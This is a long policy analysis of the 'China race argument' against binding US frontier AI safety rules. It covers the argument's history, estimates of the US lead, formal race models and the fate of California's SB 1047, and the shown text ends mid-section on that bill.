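# The China race argument against binding AI rules

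## What the China race argument says and how it entered AI policy

The China race argument is the claim that lawmakers should reject legal limits on domestic AI developers because those limits would let China take or extend the lead in AI. American technology companies have made the argument since at least 2018, and politicians and companies now use it against safety requirements for the firms that build the most capable models. People who make the argument can accept that advanced AI is dangerous and still oppose a safety law, on the ground that it would slow domestic developers but not Chinese ones.

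The strongest version of the argument starts from the premise that leadership in AI brings wealth, military strength and a say in how the rest of the world uses the technology. It adds that the American lead is short. David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", put it at six to nine months in June 2026, as Moriarty reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). Legal duties to test, document or report take time and staff, and they bind American companies but not Chinese ones. On this view, heavy enough duties would use up the lead, and developers beyond the reach of American law would build the dangerous systems anyway.

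Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, summarized the argument in May 2025 when he announced a Senate hearing on AI. He said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, 2026). In a submission to the White House on 13 March 2025, OpenAI had warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, quotes that submission and calls the policy behind it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that an extra month of speed always does more for national security than the reduction in risk from oversight.

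### Markets, armies and superintelligence

People who make the argument do not agree about what China would win.

Some proponents see the race as a contest for markets and technical standards. The White House opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by claiming that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem would set the world's AI standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. People can hold this economic version of the argument without expecting human-level AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea that it is imminent as a harmful distraction. On this view, a domestic rule reduces sales and slows adoption, but a company can make up those losses later.

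The military version of the argument is about how fast armed forces adopt AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into warfare fastest wins. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, went further when he ordered the use of AI in a range of military systems. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", with alignment meaning that an AI system reliably does what people intend. This version applies to a law on commercial models only to the extent that the armed forces depend on those models or the companies that make them.

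Another version of the argument holds that the leader in AI could gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. It starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do, and from superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues set out the reasoning in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). On this reasoning, once AI systems can carry out AI research themselves, they speed up the development of their successors. The leader's margin then widens without further human effort, and no follower can close it. The leader also uses these systems for weapons research and eventually gains the means to disable an opponent's defences cheaply, perhaps including its nuclear deterrent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that under such conditions "a lead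 of mere months could be decisive". The same year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

Which version a speaker has in mind matters because each implies a different harm from delay. If the economic version is right, a company might lose some customers during three months of compulsory testing, whereas if Aschenbrenner is right, that delay might determine who runs the world. But his version also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it, which the economic version need not. Amadori and colleagues call that belief central to the doctrine. Rendall and colleagues think nobody should count on it, and they list loss of control as a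 danger of racing, alongside being overtaken and starting a war. Aschenbrenner's version therefore makes delay most harmful, but it also gives the strongest reason for the testing that causes the delay.

### Frontier models, binding rules and unilateral rules

The laws at issue mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. A general model can do many kinds of work, such as writing code, answering medical questions and drafting contracts. Because the frontier moves every few months, legislators need a measurable criterion, and they often use the amount of computation that went into training. A law with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, covers models whose training exceeds that figure. High thresholds exempt small firms and place the whole burden on the few companies that hold the American lead, which is one reason opponents so readily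 raise the race argument against these laws.

A binding rule is a legal duty with a penalty for breach. A company's published promise to test its models is a voluntary commitment, which the company can drop as soon as a rival catches up. A statute stays in force until the legislature changes it. Supporters of binding rules want that rigidity, but it worries people who think the US lead over China is a matter of months.

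Strictly taken, the race argument is an objection only to unilateral rules, which a country adopts without matching rules in rival countries. If the United States and China imposed and enforced the same duty at the same time, both would slow down and the gap between them would stay roughly the same. The natural remedy is therefore an agreement with China. Sacks raised this objection to unilateral rules when he complained that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

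Politicians have also used the argument against joint rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gives the word as "robust" instead of "globalist", which would make the remark even broader. The Hürriyet report adds that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the country back in its race with China. Someone who rejects both kinds of rule for the same reason would still object to regulation if China signed on.

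### From the 2017 plan to the Paris speech

American fear of losing an AI race dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate that limits on American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean "we’re going to fall behind Chinese competitors". According to AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race*, industry groups used the same reasoning against antitrust action, and it was also used against privacy rules. Academics were objecting to race talk by 2018, when Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published a paper on its dangers. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites that paper and warns that such talk makes technical precautions less likely.

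The National Security Commission on AI, a federal body led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, officially endorsed the fear in 2021. "China’s plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", it wrote. It called for a larger government role: more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and new legal restrictions, including tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. By then, according to *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review, an earlier worry about anyone misusing advanced AI had narrowed to a worry about China in particular.

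OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and talk of decisive advantage spread from a few research circles to the White House. Officials came to believe that AGI might be close, that it might arrive suddenly, and that the first country to get it might stay ahead permanently. Despite believing in this race, Biden's officials regulated American developers through a 2023 executive order that required the makers of the largest models to report safety information to the government.

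Outside government, people were increasingly using the argument to oppose such duties. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". In 2024, opponents of a California safety bill warned that it would let China take the lead.

Federal policy changed direction in three weeks. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step before answering, as OpenAI's o1 had done only four months earlier. On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told federal officials to undo policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation", as quoted in The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*.

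R1 shocked Washington because it suggested that the lead was smaller than people had assumed, but they disagreed about what to do in response. Sacks took it as proof that Trump had been right to lift the safety order. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, took it as a reason to keep chips out of Chinese hands, since a "temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". That disagreement has lasted. At an event in September 2025, covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the best chips but wanted American technology to spread.

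Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy abroad on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: American technology as the global standard, no excessive regulation, no ideological bias in AI, and growth that favours workers. "Excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", he said. He also warned of authoritarian regimes that had stolen AI and used it for military and surveillance purposes. R Street's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a supporter's account, praised the speech as a rejection of European-style precautionary regulation.

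Vance's more immediate target at the Paris AI summit was Europe. He complained of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology firms, as Adamson and Madhani reported in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (2025). The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration on safe and trustworthy AI, which more than 60 countries signed, including China. Britain also declined, but its spokesman said the text was too vague on global governance and didn't adequately address national security, and that the decision was "not about the U.S." The declaration was not binding, so China's signature is weak evidence that Beijing would accept restraint. On another occasion, Vance made the race argument more starkly, saying that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." By May 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on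 state AI laws were using the same argument in Congress.

### Who built the story

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on the risks and governance of frontier AI, returned to the subject in a May 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He claims that the story of a race to superintelligence comes mainly from American actors. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke accept that there is a race to AGI but say that American companies are racing each other, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification".

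The evidence for this is fairly good but limited. China's AI+ Initiative, its fullest statement of national AI strategy, concerns the spread of AI through industry and does not mention AGI. The government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 refers only to exploring development paths for general AI. Transformer reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that one official later decided "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer is not an independent source, however, because the article's author has co-written work with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Companies also did not create the race framing alone. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces it largely to state actors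 and policy pundits.

Supporters of the race argument reply that Chinese plans also aim at leadership. The 2017 plan set 2030 as the target date, which matches OpenAI's "by 2030". The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Published plans are also poor evidence of a government's private intentions, and a Chinese lab could overtake an American one even if Beijing had not planned it. In a Hoover Institution paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) treats the contest between the two superpowers as a fact, alongside a second race among companies.

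Much of this dispute is about two different contests, one to lead in AI and the other to reach superintelligence first. The 2017 plan shows that China wants to lead, but the later documents suggest that it has not committed much to the second contest. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case therefore weakens the decisive-advantage version of the race argument most and leaves the economic version largely intact. He is also more cautious about decisive advantage than his title suggests. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let a leader lock in its position.

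### Four questions for each case

"Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. If people in Washington attach the word to everything, then finding it in a debate tells us little about whether it changed the outcome. Each law or proposal in the cases that follow therefore faces the same four questions:

1. Who used the race argument? A president can revoke a rule, while a lobbyist has to persuade someone who can.
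2. Against which duty? The argument has most force against duties that would slow the training or release of frontier models, and much less against a duty to publish a document.
3. What happened to the duty? Lawmakers may have dropped, weakened, postponed or passed it.
4. What else could explain the result? Party promises, lobbying money, quarrels over federal power and bad drafting can all sink a bill without any help from China.

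Biden's executive order shows why the last question is needed. David Sacks used the race argument against the order, which required safety reporting among other things, and Trump revoked it. But the 2024 Republican platform had already promised the repeal, and Trump carried it out on the day DeepSeek released R1. Older talk of a race may have helped to put the promise in the platform, but the DeepSeek shock, which Sacks cited as proof, came too late to have caused the repeal.

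## The premises of the argument and the evidence for each

The race argument rests on four premises: the United States has a lead over China that matters, a binding rule would use up much of that lead, China would not hold back to the same degree, and losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rule prevents. Rivalry with China is a good reason to reject a particular rule only if all four hold for that rule. Sacks argued from the short lead alone when he said that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*).

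Abiri, whose attack on the "Regulation Sacrifice" is the fullest legal critique of this reasoning, divides it into three assumptions and rejects them all. The first is that a short period of rapid, unregulated development produces a lasting technological gap. The second, which he confusingly calls the "low drag" assumption, is that safety rules slow developers down enough to matter. The third is that the security gained by reaching the frontier first outweighs the security lost by rushing.

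Abiri's list differs from the four premises in two ways. It has no separate assumption about Chinese restraint, even though a rule's effect on the lead depends on how fast both countries move. He mentions China's rules only to answer complaints about delay. He also requires a longer-lasting lead than the race argument does. Someone who expects superintelligence in two years needs the lead to last two years, and a company bidding for a contract needs it to last until the customer signs. Abiri can show that leads in AI fade within months without refuting either, and Sacks treats the same short lead as a reason to hurry.

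### How long the lead is

Sacks's figure of six to nine months is an assertion, but measured estimates are close to it. In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang gave the same range in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

The most transparent measurement comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, which found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026). CAISI adapted a statistical method used for school exams, giving each model a capability θ, as if it were a student, and each test task a difficulty δ, as if it were an exam question. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with an even chance when capability equals difficulty. CAISI fitted the capabilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks,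 which are standard sets of test tasks, and then looked for an American model of similar capability. It found GPT-5, which was eight months old. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on the resulting scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high.

DeepSeek's own test results imply a lag of only two months. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a public set of competition mathematics problems. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI wrote, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private result deserves more weight. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

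The lag also varies with the model and the skill. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from December 2025 on overall ability, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks, its nearest match was a model from February, a lag of four months.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A separate Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 is often quoted alongside this one, but it compares open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, with closed models. It puts the lag at four months. That number equals the American lead over China only if the best open model is Chinese and the best Chinese model is open.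 Chinese companies publish most of their best models, but a Chinese lab with a stronger unpublished model would be closer to the American ones than the open-weight figure suggests.

The four-month figure is also imprecise. The same estimate puts the gap at 8 index points, which would take almost seven months at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the frontier. The frontier probably moves in jumps, so a closed model may have passed a given level only recently and already be far above it. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

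Some reports describe a much smaller lead. The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). In October, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap at 3% on the LiveBench test, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese.

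Most tests have a maximum score, so when both countries' models approach it, the percentage gap between them has to shrink, even if the follower stays just as many months behind. This is a weak point in Abiri's case, because his main evidence that leads disappear is an earlier edition of the Stanford index, in which the American lead on a popular ranking fell from 9.3% to 1.7% in 13 months. On MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Estimates of the lead in months have not fallen as sharply. At the end of 2026 they stood at six to nine months, around Epoch's average for the period since 2023.

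The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the reaction shows how much two measures of the same model can differ. Two days later, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that it had "all but erased" the American lead, citing a ranking for front-end coding, which is programming the parts of software that users see. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 Sol only a week before K3, so equal scores would have meant that K3 was only days behind.

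The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, then published their cyberattack results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, K3 never took full control of a target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 did complete the whole network attack once in ten attempts, so it could still do harm despite being well behind. The testers did not convert these results into months, and K3 is also an open-weight model.

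By late November, Ahmed (2026) had reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag in AI might grow to nine months, partly because of export controls.

The evidence supports a lead of roughly half a year in publicly released models, and more in some skills. Whether that lead matters depends on what the race is for. In software engineering, the length of task that models can complete doubles about every four months, according to scaling01. At that rate, a model with an eight-month lead could complete tasks four times as long, which is a large difference if AI is about to take over AI research. In ordinary markets, price can matter more. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. None of these tests measures how well an army uses AI.

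### What a rule would cost in time

A rule shortens the lead only if it slows American developers, and whether the delay is one-off or lasting matters as much as its size. Suppose the lead is seven months and China keeps its pace. A one-off delay of three months cuts the lead to four months, where it stays. If a rule instead makes developers permanently 5% slower, they make 22.8 months of progress in 24 months and lose 1.2 months of the lead. At that rate, the lead would last almost twelve years. A law that stopped all development for three months of every year would eliminate the lead in 28 months.

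A rule can also delay a model's release while its developer works on the next one. Customers then get every model three months late, but the company's research is not three months behind, and the delay does not grow with each model. Public debate rarely separates these cases. The calculations are also based on steady progress. If AI soon speeds up its own development, losing time early sets a developer back more than losing it later, and 1.2 months is an underestimate.

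Government evaluations give a rough idea of how long testing before release would take. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 seven days after its release. CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 about three weeks after that model's release, covering general ability, cyberattacks, resistance to hijacking and willingness to answer dangerous biology questions. If a company handed over a nearly finished model, much of this testing could happen while the company made its own preparations. But these evaluations were limited, and fixing a fault can take longer than finding it.

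Approval by a regulator can take far longer. In China, the search company Baidu waited about six months to release its chatbot ERNIE Bot in 2023 while officials completed a compulsory security assessment. That delay is close to the whole of today's American lead. Approvals then sped up. Eleven companies had approval by 4 September 2023, less than a month after the new rules took effect, and Abiri says that most leading Chinese models later got through within weeks. He uses the Baidu delay to show that China regulates too, and the later speed to show that regulation need not hurt. Both points are fair, but the first companies through a new approval system can still lose half a year.

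Sacks has approval rules in mind when he attacks an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that licenses medicines in the United States. He said it would be "solving a problem I don't think we have", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. Abiri cites the real FDA as a success. After Congress gave it more money and fixed deadlines, its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. This is good evidence that a well-funded regulator works faster. But 9.9 months is longer than the lead that Sacks and Wang describe, so the example supports Sacks's argument at least as much as Abiri's.

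Much of Abiri's other evidence on delay is also indirect. IBM reported that common standards for the origin of data cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58%, but that is a company's account of its own programme, not the effect of a legal duty. Firms that Britain's financial regulator selected to test new products under supervision raised more money, but they had applied to join the scheme, and it gave them help that an ordinary duty would not. Abiri presents a survey as early data on AI regulation, but its questions to investors were about digital assets. In discussing delay, he gives no measurement of how long an audit or a reporting duty would hold up a frontier model.

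He is more persuasive when he draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Her work undermines the assumption that regulation explains why one region falls behind another. Marcus similarly argues in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China is closing the gap, but not because America has too much AI regulation. A defender of the race argument can correctly reply that new rules would close the gap faster still, but then has to say how much faster.

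Money is unlikely to be the main constraint on the largest developers. Suppose ten of them each spent $50 million a year on audits and reports, which is a generous estimate. The $500 million total would be less than 0.2% of the $285.9 billion in American private AI investment that Caixin Global reports from the Stanford index. The expense would be harder on smaller firms, unless a compute threshold exempts them. Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most. For the largest developers, the scarce resources are time, skilled staff and computing power. America has far more computing power than China, about seven times as much according to Wang and 16 times according to 80,000 Hours. A duty to publish or report does not reduce that advantage.

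### Whether China would hold back

China already has binding AI rules. Regulations on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online, took effect in March 2022. The Interim Measures for generative AI followed on 15 August 2023. They require providers to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. In July 2026 China added rules for chatbots that take on a personality and keep users company. The December 2025 draft of those rules dealt mainly with emotional dependence, children and users in distress.

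These duties have practical effect. By March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed registration. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Abiri quotes, calls the 2023 measures "quite heavy-handed". The answer to Sacks's rhetorical question about whether China would do the same as Biden is therefore more complicated than he implied.

But none of the Chinese rules requires a developer to check whether a frontier model could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses such dangers, but it is guidance and carries no penalties. The 2023 measures delay releases but not research, because they apply only to services for the public. A laboratory can train a model and use it internally without the assessment.

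Tests of Chinese models reflect these priorities. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused when CAISI gave it the practical work of developing an exploit. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Safeguards in any open-weight model offer limited protection, because anyone can download the model and remove its refusals.

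Beijing has also shown that it will loosen a rule to help its companies. The draft of the 2023 measures required a licence in every case and required generated content to be accurate. The final version dropped both requirements, and Reuters called it "far less onerous". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes China's approach as strategically lenient and thinks it may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. Her view differs less from Ó hÉigeartaigh's than it seems to, because the rules are strict about speech but light on catastrophic risk. The premise that China would not match the United States is therefore well supported for the duties in American safety bills, though it would need revising if Beijing turned its guidance into law.

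The evidence that China is racing towards general AI is weaker. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, but he also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges". The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was the commanding height of competition among major powers. These statements are consistent with wanting to lead in an important industry. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", which agrees with the published plans. Abiri warns that Beijing makes its decisions in private, so outsiders have to infer its aims from speeches and revised rules.

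Chinese companies give away their best models, which also suggests that China does not expect the first superintelligence to rule the world. If it did, it would have little reason to let them. Publishing the models makes more sense as a way to win users from richer rivals. The companies could also be publishing because they are behind, and they might stop if they took the lead.

An American slowdown would shrink the lead as long as China kept developing AI, even if it were not racing. How fast China could progress alone is uncertain, because some of its progress depends on American work. 80,000 Hours argues that China could not keep up without American help, above all American chips. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in a passage that Abiri cites, observe that "pushing the frontier forward is more difficult than catching up". If they are right, Chinese laboratories would close much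 of the gap during an American pause and then slow down, since they would have less to copy. Overtaking the United States would then take longer than simple calculations in months suggest. This weakens the race argument but does not defeat it, because the United States would still lose its lead if China only caught up.

### Whether losing the lead is the greater harm

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the problem its standard mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for every precaution. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's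 safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In an example where two teams know each other's strength, the United States has a capability of 0.6 and China has 0.4. At full enmity, China loses nothing by dropping every precaution, so the United States can be sure of winning only if its safety level is no higher than its lead of 0.2. At that level, the risk of disaster is 80%.

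If the enmity is halved to 0.5 and the United States chooses a safety level of 0.4, its score falls to 0.2, and China can win only by choosing a safety level below 0.2. Such a victory would be worth less than 0.2 to China. An American victory is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to China, so China does better by letting the United States win. The risk falls to 60%. With two teams, the leader can choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to the maximum of 1, and still win. A larger lead or less hostility therefore makes the race safer.

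If enmity is full again and American law requires a safety level of 0.3, the American score drops to 0.3, and China wins by choosing a level just under 0.1. The United States loses the race, and the risk of disaster rises above 90%. In this case, the race argument is correct within the model. If the same minimum binds both countries, China's best possible score is 0.1. The United States can then raise its own safety to 0.5 and still match that score, which lowers the risk to 50%. If enmity is 0.5, a law that binds only the United States changes nothing, because the United States would have chosen 0.4 anyway.

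The result depends on assumptions that favour the race argument. The model assumes that every increase in safety slows a team by the same amount, whereas some precautions barely slow development. It also assumes that one winner takes everything, which fits the decisive-advantage version of the argument but not a contest for markets. The model implies that the more each side sees the other's victory as equivalent to catastrophe, as some people describe a Chinese victory, the less safety the leader can maintain without losing its lead. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the danger also rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

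Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is against a country's own interests. In their view, it raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and leaves safety researchers too little time. They doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, and they think cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits of winning at much lower risk.

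In their later paper with Rendall, they explain the nuclear danger. A government may hand launch decisions to machines or strike early in a crisis if it fears that its rival's AI will soon find its submarines or stop its missiles. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such AI, and that others expect espionage to wipe out any advantage. But a government can act on a mistaken fear. AI makes such mistakes more likely because nobody can count it the way they count missiles, so each side may misjudge the balance of power.

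These are good reasons not to race, but they are less conclusive as a defence of unilateral rules. A person can oppose a crash programme for superintelligence and still worry that a particular law would let a less careful developer get there first. In 2023, for example, Dario Amodei warned Congress of grave threats from AI and also said that a pause would "hand over its power" to adversaries with different values. Cooperation would address this worry only if China agreed to it and kept its word.

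Abiri argues that rivals acquire any American capability within months, so a lead gained through deregulation brings little security. If that is true, it also limits what a domestic safety law can achieve. A law might keep an American model from helping to build a weapon, but a Chinese model without that safeguard could appear half a year later. The law would still prevent harm from American models in the meantime and give governments those months to prepare, though this is a smaller benefit than he claims.

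No measurement settles whether losing the lead is worse than the harm a rule prevents. The answer depends on how likely a catastrophe is without the rule, how much the rule lowers that likelihood, and how bad it would be to come second. The economic and decisive-advantage versions of the argument differ greatly on how bad coming second would be.

### Which rules are most exposed

The race argument does not apply to "regulation" in general, because the answer depends so much on the form of delay. The table below shows how much of a seven-month lead would remain after two years under several hypothetical rules if China kept its pace.

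| Rule | Lead in released models | Lead in development |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety plans and report incidents (slows work by 0.5%) | 6.9 months | 6.9 months |
| Test each model for one month before release | 6 months | 7 months |
| Wait six months for approval before release | 1 month | 7 months |
| Stop development for three months each year | 1 month | 1 month |

The figures for tests and approval assume that developers keep working on the next model while they wait. Developers may still lose some revenue and learn less from users, so the true lead in development would be a little shorter than seven months.

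The argument is strongest against a unilateral halt to development and against a fixed limit on training computation, since competitors erase the lead once they reach that limit. It also has force against an approval system without deadlines, as Baidu's six months suggest, but is much weaker against short tests with a fixed deadline. It has very little force against duties to publish a safety plan, report an accident or protect employees who raise concerns, unless the paperwork grows far beyond what those duties need. Sam Altman left room for such rules when he asked the Senate in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

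Which of the two columns matters more depends on what someone fears. A company that fears losing customers should care about released models, so a six-month approval process seriously threatens it. Someone who fears that the first superintelligence will decide the future should care about development, and a rule that delays only the public release hardly reduces a lead in development.

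## State frontier AI laws that were vetoed, weakened or passed, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions before training a model and before releasing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Opponents raised the rivalry with China both times. New York and Illinois then passed frontier AI laws, while a Republican bill in Utah failed after the White House objected.

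### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Under the text archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon that killed large numbers of people or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

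Under the early August version, the state could fine a developer 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that just met the cost threshold, the fines would be about $10 million and $30 million.

Developers judged the risk of their models themselves and needed no official's approval, so the bill was closer to a duty to test than to the Chinese approval system that held up Baidu. A California Assembly committee analysis called its requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. But the delay was hard to predict because the bill set no deadline for testing and no measure of how much risk was unreasonable. A cautious company might have held a model back for months for fear of a lawsuit. Some duties also applied before training, so they could have slowed development as well as release.

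### How opponents used China

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the race argument most bluntly. It claimed on a campaign website that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The site also offered voters a form letter to send to their representatives.

Andreessen Horowitz made its detailed case in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a 14-page letter to Wiener. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote near the start that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was "the worst time" to impose new burdens. He hardly mentioned China after that, and the letter's seven main headings are about other subjects: startups, criminal penalties, civil liability, California's economy, vague wording, the shutdown requirement and open-source models.

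Ramaswamy later mentioned China again as one of the places developers might move to. This fits badly with his point that developers could escape the bill by leaving California. A company that moves from San Francisco to Texas is still American, so its move would hurt California but do little to help China. The race argument works only if the bill binds American developers wherever they are based, a reading that Ramaswamy attributed to Wiener and rejected.

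OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed the bill on different grounds in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter of 21 August. He named China once, writing that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China". He used national security mainly to argue that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier models. Chemical, biological and nuclear risks, he wrote, called for federal expertise, which competing state agencies would dilute.

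Kwon said OpenAI supported federal regulation, and a federal duty to test models would slow the company as much as a Californian one, so his objection to state regulation was not strictly the race argument. He came closer to that argument when he warned that SB 1047 would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of the state.

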